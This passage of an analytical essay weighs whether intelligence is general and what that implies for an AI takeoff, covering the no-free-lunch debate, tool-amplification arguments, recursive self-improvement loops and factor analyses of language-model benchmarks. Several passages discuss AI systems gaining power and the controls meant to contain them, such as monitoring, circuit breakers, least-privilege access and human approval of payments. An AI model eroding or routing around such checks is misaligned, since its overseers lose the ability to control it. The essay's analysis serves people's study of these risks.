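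Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, suggest measuring generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as a system's expected performance on tasks drawn from some range, and they don't assume that a single inner capacity explains the results. This avoids the argument about whether intelligence is one real thing, but the argument about weights remains because someone still has to choose the range of tasks and how often each one comes up.

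Dhar and colleagues add that an average can hide important differences, since one system may fail only on the hardest tasks and another on trivial ones. They would therefore also record how performance falls as tasks get harder. But this requires an agreed order of difficulty, which may be hard to find because the tasks that are easiest for people are often the hardest for machines.

A single number can still be useful for comparing similar systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each AI model one capability score and finds that the score predicts benchmark results well, though some models are better in one domain and worse in another. This evidence comes only from today's AI models, so it does not show that one scale would also fit ants and people.

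### The no-free-lunch theorem

In a 2017 essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible, Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as "general" intelligence, and that "we know this for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem.

The theorem has several versions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes one about programs that learn to sort things into two categories. Averaged over all possible problems of this kind, every learning method correctly sorts exactly 50% of the examples it has not yet seen.

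Suppose, for example, that a coin has come up heads three times in a row. Of all the possible sequences that start this way, half continue with heads and half with tails. If every sequence is equally likely, predicting heads is no better than predicting tails. More evidence does not help, because even after a thousand heads in a row, half of the possible sequences continue with tails.

Chollet concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a particular problem. He wrote that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human.

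As the previous section explained, Yudkowsky replied for MIRI that the real world has regularities and that some methods can learn more of them than others. For example, after four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of another head at (4 + 1)/(4 + 0 + 2), or 5/6. This would be no better than saying 50% if all sequences were equally likely, but it is much better for a coin with an unknown bias. Yudkowsky thinks it would be perverse to deny that the methods in the coin example become more general as they go from a fixed guess of 73% to Laplace's rule, then a human, then Solomonoff induction.

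Yudkowsky makes the same point about Chollet's octopus. People can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, because human minds solve a broader problem. The Moon is very different from the places where humans evolved, but people can still learn from experience there.

This seems to decisively answer Chollet's use of the theorem. If an average over all possible problems were the right test, a human would do no better than an octopus or a fixed guess, and hardly anyone on either side believes that. Legg and Hutter had already replied similarly in 2007, pointing out that the theorem, unlike their measure, gives all problems equal weight.

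In experiments, Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, then trained neural networks designed for computer vision on them. The networks still learned useful patterns, although the data had none of the spatial structure of a picture. Goldblum and colleagues argue that data from very different parts of the real world are simple in similar ways, so one learning method can work for many kinds of data. They also note that a few types of neural network now do jobs that used to need separate, specialised methods.

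Critics can still make the weaker claim that generalising might be very hard for some deeper reason. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on an online forum, raises this possibility, though it accepts that the no-free-lunch theorems are uninteresting here because a system only needs to do well in most environments, not all. The claim is possible but remains a conjecture. Legg and Hutter also considered whether some broader theorem might limit how intelligent a computable agent could be, and knew of none.

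Yudkowsky's ranking is limited because it ranks only methods of prediction. Leike and Hutter explain that changing the reference machine adds only a limited number of mistakes for a pure predictor like Solomonoff induction, but that there is no such guarantee for an agent. A predictor finds out what happened next whether or not it guessed correctly, while an agent finds out only what follows from the actions it takes. If it starts out convinced that an action is disastrous, it may never try it and so never learn otherwise. Takeoff arguments are mostly about agents, and a clear ranking of predictors does not automatically provide a ranking of agents.

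### LeCun, Hassabis and specialised AI

In December 2025, LeCun and Hassabis debated, in part, whether human intelligence is general. The Decoder reported that LeCun used chess as an example of how specialised humans are, saying they "suck" at it because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him arguing that humans think they are general because they consider only the problems they can imagine.

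Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he said that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, the mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any computation, so in principle they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

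Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues replied in a 2026 paper that humans are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can deal with only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Both sides have a weak argument. Being able to compute anything in principle doesn't show that one mind is more general than another, because it is a yes-or-no property that even an old laptop would have if it had unlimited memory. The fact that humans can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems is also weaker evidence against human generality than it sounds, because almost all of those problems have no pattern for anyone to learn. Chollet's use of the no-free-lunch theorem had the same problem. Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on that theorem when they argue that no AI could be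 good at literally everything.

Their better argument is that resources are limited. A system that divides a fixed amount of energy and computing power among many tasks has less for each, and learning one task can interfere with learning another. They think that an AI asked to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would probably be worse at predicting the structures than a specialist such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. This is a reason to expect specialists to do best with a given amount of resources. It does not rule out a generalist with far more resources than a human brain, which could be worse than the best specialist at every task and still better than people at all of them.

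Goldfeder and colleagues propose a target for AI, superhuman adaptable intelligence, that also includes learning useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. But one system may learn languages quickly and laboratory work slowly, while another does the opposite, so a single ranking by speed also requires weighting the skills. They include tasks outside the human range only if those tasks have "utility", which they say they have not yet defined precisely. Some people would define it by economic value and others by what a society agrees is important, and the two definitions could lead to opposite rankings of the same two systems.

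## The case that human ability depends mostly on tools and institutions

LeCun and Hassabis were arguing about what a human mind can learn, which is a separate question from how much of what people achieve comes from their minds. Defenders of the tool-amplification view think people overestimate the mind's contribution, and their best evidence is history. People 20,000 years ago had brains much like those of people today, yet their economies barely grew and none of them could have built a bicycle.

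### Similar brains, very different powers

Jebari and Lundborg draw a distinction much like Vinding's in *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018). They use "intelligence" to mean individual cognitive ability, while their "techne", a Greek word for craft, is close to goal-achieving ability. They observe that human intelligence has changed little over historical time, but human techne has improved considerably. Vinding makes the same argument about a longer period, and adds that some groups of people more than 20,000 years ago may have had brains 15–20% larger than today's average.

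Human brains stayed the same while people went from stone tools to spacecraft, so brains alone cannot explain the progress. The number of people, the knowledge they inherited, and the equipment and institutions they worked with all changed. Tools and culture can therefore evidently raise human power enormously without better brains.

Better brains could still add a lot. History can teach us a lot about the effects of better tools and institutions but nothing about the effects of better brains, because brains stayed about the same while tools and institutions improved. The closest thing to a test of better brains is the disputed comparison between humans and chimpanzees.

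Jebari and Lundborg also think that techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does, and conclude that if machines overtook human techne, the transition would probably be long. A surgeon in a modern hospital and a farmer in a village without electricity may have equally good brains, but the surgeon has a much better chance of curing a burst appendix. Machines could overtake the worst-equipped people long before they overtook the best-equipped. Yudkowsky's point that the village idiot and Einstein are close together doesn't answer this argument, because it is about brains rather than techne.

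Suppose the best-equipped person has 1,000 times the techne of the worst-equipped, and machine techne doubles every year. Machines would then take about ten years to cross the human range. If the range were only fourfold, they would take two years. But if machine techne doubled every month, they would cross even the wider range in about ten months. A wider range makes the transition longer at any given growth rate, but how long it takes also depends on that rate.

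Machines also might not start at the lowest level of techne. Much of the variation in techne comes from money, schooling and access to equipment, and a company can give a new AI system a library and a well-stocked laboratory on its first day. Trust and working relationships, which Ord expects a new superintelligence to lack, are harder to provide.

### Vinding's two models

Vinding describes two models of progress at opposite ends of a spectrum. In Model 1, individual human cognitive ability is by far the main bottleneck to economic and technological growth. In Model 2, it is an important bottleneck alongside many others, such as energy, mining, manufacturing and scientific instruments.

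The models have different implications for what happens as machines overtake people at more and more mental tasks.

| Human cognitive abilities that machines surpass | Growth on Model 1 | Growth on Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A few, such as arithmetic | People's remaining abilities still hold it back | Machines already contribute a good deal, alongside many other tools |
| 80 or 90% | It explodes if these include the abilities that matter most | It stays roughly on trend, and the other bottlenecks matter more |
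| 100% | AI improves itself, and the economy doubles in months or weeks | It still stays roughly on trend, because the other bottlenecks remain |

An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one that doubles every two months grows by 6,300% a year. Vinding estimates a less than 20% chance that self-improving AI will make the economy double in under a year.

To illustrate Model 2, Vinding imagines removing all combustion engines or all telecommunications from the world of 1950. Vinding is surely right that growth would have turned negative and could not have resumed until people had rebuilt them or found substitutes, but removing all the engineers would have had much the same effect. Thought experiments like this can show that a part is necessary, but not that it is the bottleneck, the part whose improvement would speed up the whole most.

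Vinding's stronger argument is that computers have been vastly superhuman at calculation for decades, and scientists and engineers rely on them everywhere, yet growth has not exploded. If anything, Vinding argues, it has slowed. A defender of Model 1 can reply that calculation was never the ability that mattered, and that growth will explode when machines surpass people at something like strategic planning or writing code. Vinding asks why those abilities should be so different, and doubts they would do much for chip production, which depends largely on how advanced the existing machinery is.

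One reason AI might differ from earlier tools is that a calculator needs someone to decide what to calculate, so it sits idle most of the time however fast it gets. A machine that can also choose the next problem, write the program and interpret the result doesn't have to wait for a user.

A reader who discussed the models with Vinding granted that there are many bottlenecks but raised another objection. It takes about twenty years to raise and train a skilled worker, so the supply of skilled workers can't grow quickly. If machines could do the same jobs and factories could build them in days, the workforce could grow very quickly, including the part that mines ore and builds factories. Vinding replied that machines have been taking over jobs gradually for a long time, and gave the example of robots, whose numbers were growing by roughly 12% a year.

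The reader's argument seems stronger than Vinding's reply. A technology's growth rate before it can replace what people use is a poor guide to its growth rate afterwards. Someone extrapolating from personal computer sales in 1975 would have missed the boom that followed. Vinding's reply would be stronger if machines kept overtaking people one narrow task at a time, because then demand would never jump suddenly.

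### Intel as a self-improving superintelligence

In 2010 the software engineer Ramez Naam argued that greater-than-human intelligences already exist. They are groups of people who work together with software and large stores of shared knowledge, and they do things that no unaided person could. Vinding quotes Naam's main example, the chip maker Intel:

1. Intel's engineers use computers to design new processors.
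2. The new processors make the engineers' computers faster.
3. Faster computers can run more sophisticated simulations, and design software can take over more of the work.
4. The engineers use these computers to design the next processors.

Intel therefore uses its tools to build better tools, which is roughly what Good expected of an ultraintelligent machine. But this did not produce runaway growth. Naam notes that Intel and Google both grew more slowly in percentage terms as they got bigger, and concludes that positive feedback usually meets negative feedback eventually. Vinding adds that Intel depends entirely on a world economy of which it is a tiny part.

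The example shows that self-improvement doesn't have to be explosive, but it is less convincing as a forecast. A company's sales can slow because it has run out of customers, and Intel's chips kept improving exponentially for decades even as its business grew more slowly. More importantly, each generation of chips sped up only part of the loop. The simulations ran faster, but the engineers who decided what to simulate thought at the same speed as before.

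Calling Intel a superintelligence also hides a difference between a group and a mind. Crivello cites an online experiment in which 1.2 million people jointly controlled one game of Pokémon. They took 394 hours to finish it, while one child can finish it in about 25. Companies organise themselves much better by dividing the work, but a good deal is lost between the people who do the parts. Intel's record doesn't show what a single mind could do if it knew everything Intel's staff know.

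Naam later made a sharper version of the argument, in a passage quoted by the essayist Gwern. Naam argues that to keep improving itself, an AI must outdo the whole team that built it, since one engineer could not have built it alone. Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and calculates that an AI twice as intelligent as its team could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

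The 70% seems to be a mistake. If the team is at level 1 and the AI is at level 2, the team has solved a design problem of difficulty 2², or 4. In the same time, the AI should be able to solve a problem twice as hard, with a difficulty of 8, and so design a mind at level √8, or about 2.8, which is about 40% better than itself. Its successors would reach about 3.4, then 3.7, and never get past 4. On Naam's assumption there is still no explosion, but the early gains are large, and an AI at nearly four times the level of the team that built the first one would be significant.

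### Chollet's self-improving civilisation

Chollet extends the argument from companies to civilisation. He wrote in the 2017 essay that when a scientist makes a breakthrough, much of the work happens in computers, other researchers, notes and mathematical notation. The scientist's own thinking may matter no more to the process than a single transistor does to a chip. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read, and so could not have done much with the gift.

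Chollet concludes that circumstances, rather than brains, limit what people can achieve. In his view, the ability to design AI lies mainly in shared tools. Those tools have been improving one another for a long time, and he argues that "better brains" will affect that process no more than earlier inventions did.

Crivello accepts most of the premise, and guesses that the century people are born in accounts for 99% of their ability to control their environment. But he argues that individual intelligence still matters at the frontier of knowledge. Einstein discovered special relativity in 1905 while working in a patent office, when many other physicists had better libraries, jobs and colleagues. AI companies also pay a few researchers enormous salaries, which would be odd if brains were not scarce.

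Einstein is a hand-picked example, but the distinction is good. Inherited tools explain why an ordinary physics student today can solve problems that Newton could not, but they explain much less about why one researcher gets further than another with the same tools. This matters because a takeoff depends on what happens at the frontier of research.

In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky mainly objects to the inference that because this loop already exists, it will continue at the same speed. He calls this the "precedented, therefore harmless" fallacy. A nuclear bomb and a savings account both contain positive feedback, since neutrons release more neutrons and money earns more money. Someone who knew only that about them would have little basis for judging which was dangerous.

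Much depends on how long each turn of the loop takes. Ord calls this the "generation time" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and thinks it is neglected. A system that gets 10% better on each turn doubles after a little over seven turns. That takes about fifteen years if each turn takes two years, and about seven months if each takes a month. Civilisation's loop has been slow partly because it depends on people, who have to learn, publish, persuade and train their successors.

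Speeding up the slowest part can therefore change the speed of the whole. Suppose a new chip takes 24 months, 18 for people to design it and 6 for a factory to make it. If AI made the design work ten times faster, the total would fall to 7.8 months, and the loop would run about three times as fast. If design had taken only 6 of the 24 months, the same speedup would cut the total to 18.6 months, making the loop less than a third faster. In both cases, the factory would then take up most of the remaining time. Vinding describes this kind of limit in saying that even a million times as many software developers would soon run into shortages of hardware and energy.

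Chollet also wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky answers by imagining AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but still have to wait for their computers. He guesses that progress might speed up only 50-fold, which would still be a great deal. If research alternates between thinking and waiting, his guess implies that waiting takes up just 2% of the time at human speed. Yudkowsky assumes that the researchers would switch to smaller and quicker experiments, so 2% is not absurd, but it is a strong assumption, and the 50-fold estimate depends on it.

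### The same tools, with a faster connection

Even if people owe their power to tools, an AI can use tools too. Yudkowsky asks why human dependence on outside tools should slow down an AI whose tools are on board and permanently connected to it. A program can call another program thousands of times a second, much faster than a person can read a screen and type a reply. Unlike each new generation of people, copies of an AI also don't have to learn mathematics from the beginning.

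He gives the example of Go, where human skill is cultural in the way Chollet describes. Masters learn from centuries of recorded games and from other masters, and no human, however gifted, could reinvent all that knowledge alone and then beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, began with only the rules, played against itself for three days, and became far better than any human.

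Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think such games are misleading. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare a similar game-playing program, AlphaZero, with self-driving cars. Both improve through a feedback loop. A better car can drive in more realistic conditions, which yields better data for improving it further. AlphaZero needed only a few hours because it could lose a million games without hurting anyone, while the cars needed more than two decades.

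They expect the same of other work with serious consequences. Drug trials and experiments with economic policy involve people, and no society will let AI developers run them as fast as a computer can plan them. Much of the knowledge within a company is also unwritten, so an AI would have to learn it on the job, perhaps separately in each company.

A fast connection to tools is therefore a large advantage when the whole loop runs on a computer, and a much smaller one when part of it takes place on roads or in hospitals. AI research is closer to Go than to driving or medicine. A new training method is code, and researchers can test it without public permission, although a large experiment may take a long time. The tool-amplification view is weakest against the software loop that Chan and colleagues describe.

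### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to avoid the word "intelligence". They agree with the many-abilities view that no single scale can rank different species, and they also think intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. They replace it with capability, which is roughly what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to modify one's environment. They think power makes an AI system dangerous.

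On this view, technology has increased human power so much that people can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that modern humans are, in a sense, "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. They also say that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people with the help of AI.

The comparison with earlier people also shows that one group can become overwhelmingly more powerful than another without having better brains. Societies with better technology have often treated others terribly. If ability depends mostly on tools, it matters a great deal who controls the best ones.

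Another problem with comparing AI to people with AI is that it is hard for the people to lose, since a person who has a machine can do whatever the machine can do. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a person teamed with an AI can hardly do better than defer to it. The team plays as well as the AI, but the person adds nothing. The two think few real tasks are like chess, but that is an empirical claim, and their definition of power can't settle it.

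Institutions are as important to Narayanan and Kapoor's case as tools. Factory owners began to buy electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but for nearly forty years the benefits hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Large gains came only after owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to need decades to adapt to AI as well. A new company built around AI from the start might adapt much faster, though it would still have to deal with customers, suppliers and regulators that had not adapted.

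Distinguishing capability from power also leads Narayanan and Kapoor to a different approach to safety. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. People who worry about superintelligence often assume that a sufficiently capable system will acquire great power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop capable systems from acquiring that power, using methods such as monitoring, circuit breakers, and the computer security rule that no one should have more access than a task requires.

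*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) clarifies this position without retreating from it. In it, they admit that they should have said more about recursive self-improvement. They do not expect it to produce superintelligence, because many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, and it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also repeat that the AI community is nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That judgement now looks wrong, at least for the broad sense in which Ord uses the term, given how much of Anthropic's research and development is now done by AI without close supervision, but their claim about outside limits doesn't depend on that judgement.

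### Whether the tools depend on people

History and the Intel example show that people depend on tools. Whether the tools also need people is a separate question, and it is the one that matters for takeoff. Horses on a nineteenth-century farm could do little useful work without ploughs and carts, but ploughing did not require horses, and tractors replaced them.

Intel's engineers could not design a modern chip without computers. Even if everything Naam wrote about Intel in 2010 was true, computers may eventually be able to do the work without engineers. Vinding calls human ingenuity "just one component" of the system that builds new machines. If that is right, something else might one day replace that component.

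Defenders of the tool-amplification view can answer that an AI company with no human staff would still depend on the rest of the economy, from mines to chip factories. This is a good reason to doubt that AI could take off from a single computer. But those industries depend on people only as long as machines can't run them. Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion could also include chip production, and expects that kind to spread power more widely than one in software alone.

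Yudkowsky goes further and suggests that an AI able to design its own biological machinery could stop needing most of what the human economy produces. Nobody knows how hard that would be, and the first such machinery would presumably have to be made in existing laboratories, which people run.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's dependence on people is partly a matter of choice. They write that many of the limits on AI's power are external "and should be". A bank, for example, can require a person to approve large payments even if its software could make them alone. They expect companies to be constantly tempted to remove such steps, which take time, but they hope the errors of poorly controlled AI will be expensive enough to deter them. If AI became so reliable that a human check seldom caught anything, however, companies would have less commercial reason to keep it, and laws might be needed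 to preserve it.

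## Whether test scores reveal one general ability

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to discuss power rather than intelligence, but psychologists have measured what they call general intelligence for more than a century. In the last few years, researchers have applied the same statistical methods to AI models. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, and this pattern is often more consistent than it is among people. This is the main numerical evidence that AI models differ in how much they have of one general ability, and how strong that evidence is depends on what the statistics measure.

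### How to find a general factor

The raw material is a table of scores with a row for each person or AI model and a column for each test.

1. Rescale each test so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship.
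3. Find the weighted sum of the tests that separates the test-takers most widely, using weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component.
4. Divide its variance by the total variance of all the tests. The result is the first component's share.

Suppose three tests each have a variance of 1, and every pair correlates at 0.7. Because the correlations are equal, the first component gives each test the same weight, 1/√3. The unweighted sum of the scores has a variance of 3 + 6 × 0.7 = 7.2, where the 3 comes from the tests' own variances and the 6 from counting each of the three pairs twice. The weights divide this by 3, so the first component has a variance of 2.4, which is 80% of the total variance of 3.

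If K tests all correlate at r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. That share would be 33% even if the three tests were completely unrelated, so 80% is a little less impressive than it seems.

Many researchers instead use factor analysis, which separates the variance that the tests share from the variance specific to each test, including measurement error. In the same example, a single factor accounts for 70% of the total variance and 100% of the shared variance. The same scores can yield 80%, 70% or 100%, so percentages from different papers are often not comparable.

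Chance correlations between tests can also make one component larger than the rest, especially in small samples. Researchers therefore often run a "parallel analysis", in which they shuffle the scores or generate random ones and measure how large the first component gets by chance alone.

A large share means that the test-takers differ mostly along one dimension. It doesn't measure how able they are, because step 1 removes the average, so a hundred weak models could have a very strong general factor. Nobody can calculate a general factor for a single mind.

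### General intelligence in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the rest, and he proposed that a single "general intelligence" was responsible. Later researchers found this pattern, called the positive manifold, in many cultures and with many sets of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in test scores. That fits the average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 cited in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). If twelve tests all correlated at that level, the first component would account for 50–54% of the variance.

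The pattern is well established, but its cause is much less certain. General factors from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, and people's scores help predict their school results, job performance and health.

Spearman attributed the correlations between tests to a single underlying ability, which some later psychologists identified with mental processing speed or a particular brain network. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that tests correlate because each draws on many small mental processes and any two tests share some of them. If there are 100 independent processes and each test uses a random 70, two tests will share about 49, and their scores will correlate at 49/70, or 0.7. Three such tests would reproduce the 80% in the worked example, even though nobody in this imaginary population has a general ability.

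A third explanation is that abilities strengthen one another as people develop. A child who learns to read well picks up more words, which makes mathematics problems easier to understand. After some years the abilities correlate, even if they started out unrelated.

Krakauer therefore distinguishes "psychometric g", the statistical pattern, from "psychological g", a single capacity that causes it. The evidence for the pattern is overwhelming, but the other two explanations can account for it without a single capacity.

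Even psychological g would not put all minds on one scale. Ilić and Gignac mention studies that found general factors in dogs and orangutans, but a general factor in dogs only ranks dogs against other dogs.

### Studies of AI models

Ilić and Gignac collected scores for 3,862 language models from a public leaderboard in March 2024 and cut the list to 591 by removing near-duplicates. Scores on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics all correlated positively with one another, with an average correlation of 0.73. They estimated that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They had expected to find four narrower abilities as well, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

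Two later studies used a newer version of the same leaderboard. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle, from logical deduction to spotting sarcasm. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models to compare six possible factor structures. They preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark (a standard test for AI).

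Two other studies drew on a leaderboard run by the firm Artificial Analysis. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor across 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot with 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or multi-step work with software tools. Krakauer compiled a smaller set of scores, mostly from developers' own reports.

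| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the main factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% of total variance |

The five studies are not fully independent confirmations, because four of them rely on two leaderboards. The samples also include fewer independent models than they appear to. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the public leaderboard are adjusted or merged versions of a few base models. Zhu counts the same model more than once if it ran at different reasoning settings, although merging these entries made the main factor stronger.

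The shares are higher than in people, and some of the difference comes from the tests. A model does not get tired, so researchers can give it thousands of questions and measure its performance precisely. Ilić and Gignac's average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63 when they used only their six shortest tests. Their tests were also similar, since nine of the 12 came from a single collection of exam questions and none covered spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac reply that even the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60.

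A low correlation between two tests can also result from poor tests rather than two separate abilities. The lowest correlation in their table, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam. Both sets were short, and the average model answered only about a third of the questions correctly, when guessing would have got a quarter right.

A factor's strength also doesn't tell us what ability it represents. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on creativity alone, in six domains, and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. That factor remained after controlling for reasoning ability. If creativity tests and exam questions can each produce a dominant factor, and the two factors differ, then dominance alone doesn't justify calling either one general intelligence.

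### Models that improve together

In a school with pupils aged from 6 to 16, shoe size correlates with spelling because older pupils tend to have bigger feet and spell better. Scores on different tests can correlate across AI models for a similar reason, because newer models tend to be better at everything, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the tests measure one general ability.

Pooling models from different years can make two tests correlate strongly even when they are unrelated among models released in the same year. Suppose two such tests each have a standard deviation of 5 points within each year, and the average score on both is 30 in the first year, 50 in the second and 70 in the third. Across all three years, the tests correlate at 0.91.

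Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank models and found a typical correlation of 0.73 between two rankings. It warns that one of the benchmarks has results for models from 2019 to late 2025, and that models so far apart will come out in the same order on almost any test.

Krakauer removed the trend by predicting each score from the model's release date and analysing what was left. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77% and all the correlations stayed positive, so general improvement over time explains some of the factor but not most of it.

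Zhu made a similar adjustment and got a less certain answer. The main factor's share of the variance common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7, so the adjustment could have reduced the share by a lot or not at all.

Model size has a similar effect. In Kearns's data, the average correlation between puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after controlling for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. But when Kearns rescaled the scores and did not control for size, the dominant factor split into two large ones, with 41% and 37% of the shared variance. The new scale stretches differences near the top and bottom, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts about as much as one from 50% to 67%. A similar rescaling of Zhu's data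 made the main factor stronger.

A defender of the single-scale view can also object to these adjustments. If making a model bigger gives it more general ability, then adjusting for size removes part of the ability researchers are trying to measure. Hardy and colleagues' results fit this reading quite well. Models' scores on the general factor rise strongly with size, while most of the benchmark-specific factors hardly change. The exception is a test of broad knowledge, where bigger models do better than their general factor scores alone would predict.

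The effect of shared training data is harder to remove. Most developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text. If models differ mainly in how much of this text they learned from and how well they learned it, their scores will vary mainly along one dimension, much like those of pupils who follow the same curriculum for different numbers of years. The pupils' scores in history and chemistry would correlate even if the two subjects required separate abilities. Researchers would need many models with very different training to test this explanation, and the leaderboards contain few of those.

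### Whether the general factor is getting weaker

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI rose and then fell. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among the four models after that. According to Krakauer, this happened because developers at first all relied on bigger models and more data, and later specialised in different ways, for example by training models to reason at length before answering.

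The last number is almost worthless because it comes from only four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models in the middle group, the first component reached 64% by chance about one time in twenty, and it would do so more often with four. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a reliable test.

The earlier part of the decline has more support. On five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between two groups of seven models, and both figures are well above chance. But one unusual model can change the result a lot in a group that small. Tests that have become too easy could also produce a decline. As models approach full marks, the remaining differences between their scores are mostly noise, which does not correlate across tests, so the factor would weaken even if no developer had specialised.

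After removing the first component, Krakauer finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations between tests are negative, and takes this to mean that models gain one ability at the expense of another. Some of the negative correlation is arithmetic. The five tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests, this alone would make the average leftover correlation about −0.25, and Krakauer's is −0.24.

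The correlations between individual pairs of tests are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic still correlates with coding. This suggests at least two narrower groups of abilities beneath the general factor.

Zhu's strong factor from July 2026 neither confirms nor refutes a recent weakening, because Zhu did not compare one generation of models with the next. Zhu pooled models with different release dates, whereas Krakauer's decline appears only within short periods. When Krakauer pooled models too, the first component on the four benchmarks stayed above 90% throughout. Zhu also used more benchmarks, and mostly newer ones, which are less likely to be worn out.

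### A single index and what it leaves out

If one factor captures most of the differences between models, it makes sense to give each model one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, does this by fitting a curve for each benchmark that converts a model's index value into an expected score. The index can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never run on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks.

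Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. The first component explains about half the variance and has positive weights for all the benchmarks listed. That share is well below those in the other studies and about the same as in people. The difference from the other studies probably comes partly from the choice of tests, which include video questions, computer games and operating a desktop computer. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

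A second, much smaller component was borderline statistically significant. Models that score high on it are good at multi-step tasks with software tools but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding and similar work, and this did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

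Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce almost the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, and raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and models improve at many tasks together only because customers want many abilities and companies pay to develop them all.

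There is some evidence for both the deep and the contingent explanation. Early language models beat specialised systems at many language tasks after learning only to predict text, which suggests the deep one. Claudiness suggests the contingent one, as does developers' current spending on specialised training data for particular industries. The truth could easily be a mixture, in which training on one task helps with similar ones and does little for the rest.

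The difference matters for takeoff, because in a contingent world an AI that made its successors better at coding would not automatically make them better at biology. It would also need biological training data. Researchers cannot tell which world we live in from a table of benchmark scores, but they might find out by deliberately improving one ability and measuring the effect on the others.

### New tasks, new training and higher scores

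A single overall score helps predict how a model will do on a new test if the test resembles the old ones. Zhu left out each of the four work-related benchmarks in turn and predicted models' scores on it from their average on the other eleven. The average explained 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, although the average did better with some prediction methods. A single score is therefore useful to a buyer who wants a rough ranking of similar models.

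But the eleven tests included the other three work-related ones, and all twelve were on the same leaderboard. Less familiar tests can give very different results. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, a puzzle about finding the missing piece of a pattern. Psychologists regard it as one of the best measures of general reasoning in people. When the researchers presented it as pictures, the models' scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks. The models did better with a text version than with the pictures, the opposite of what the researchers found in people.

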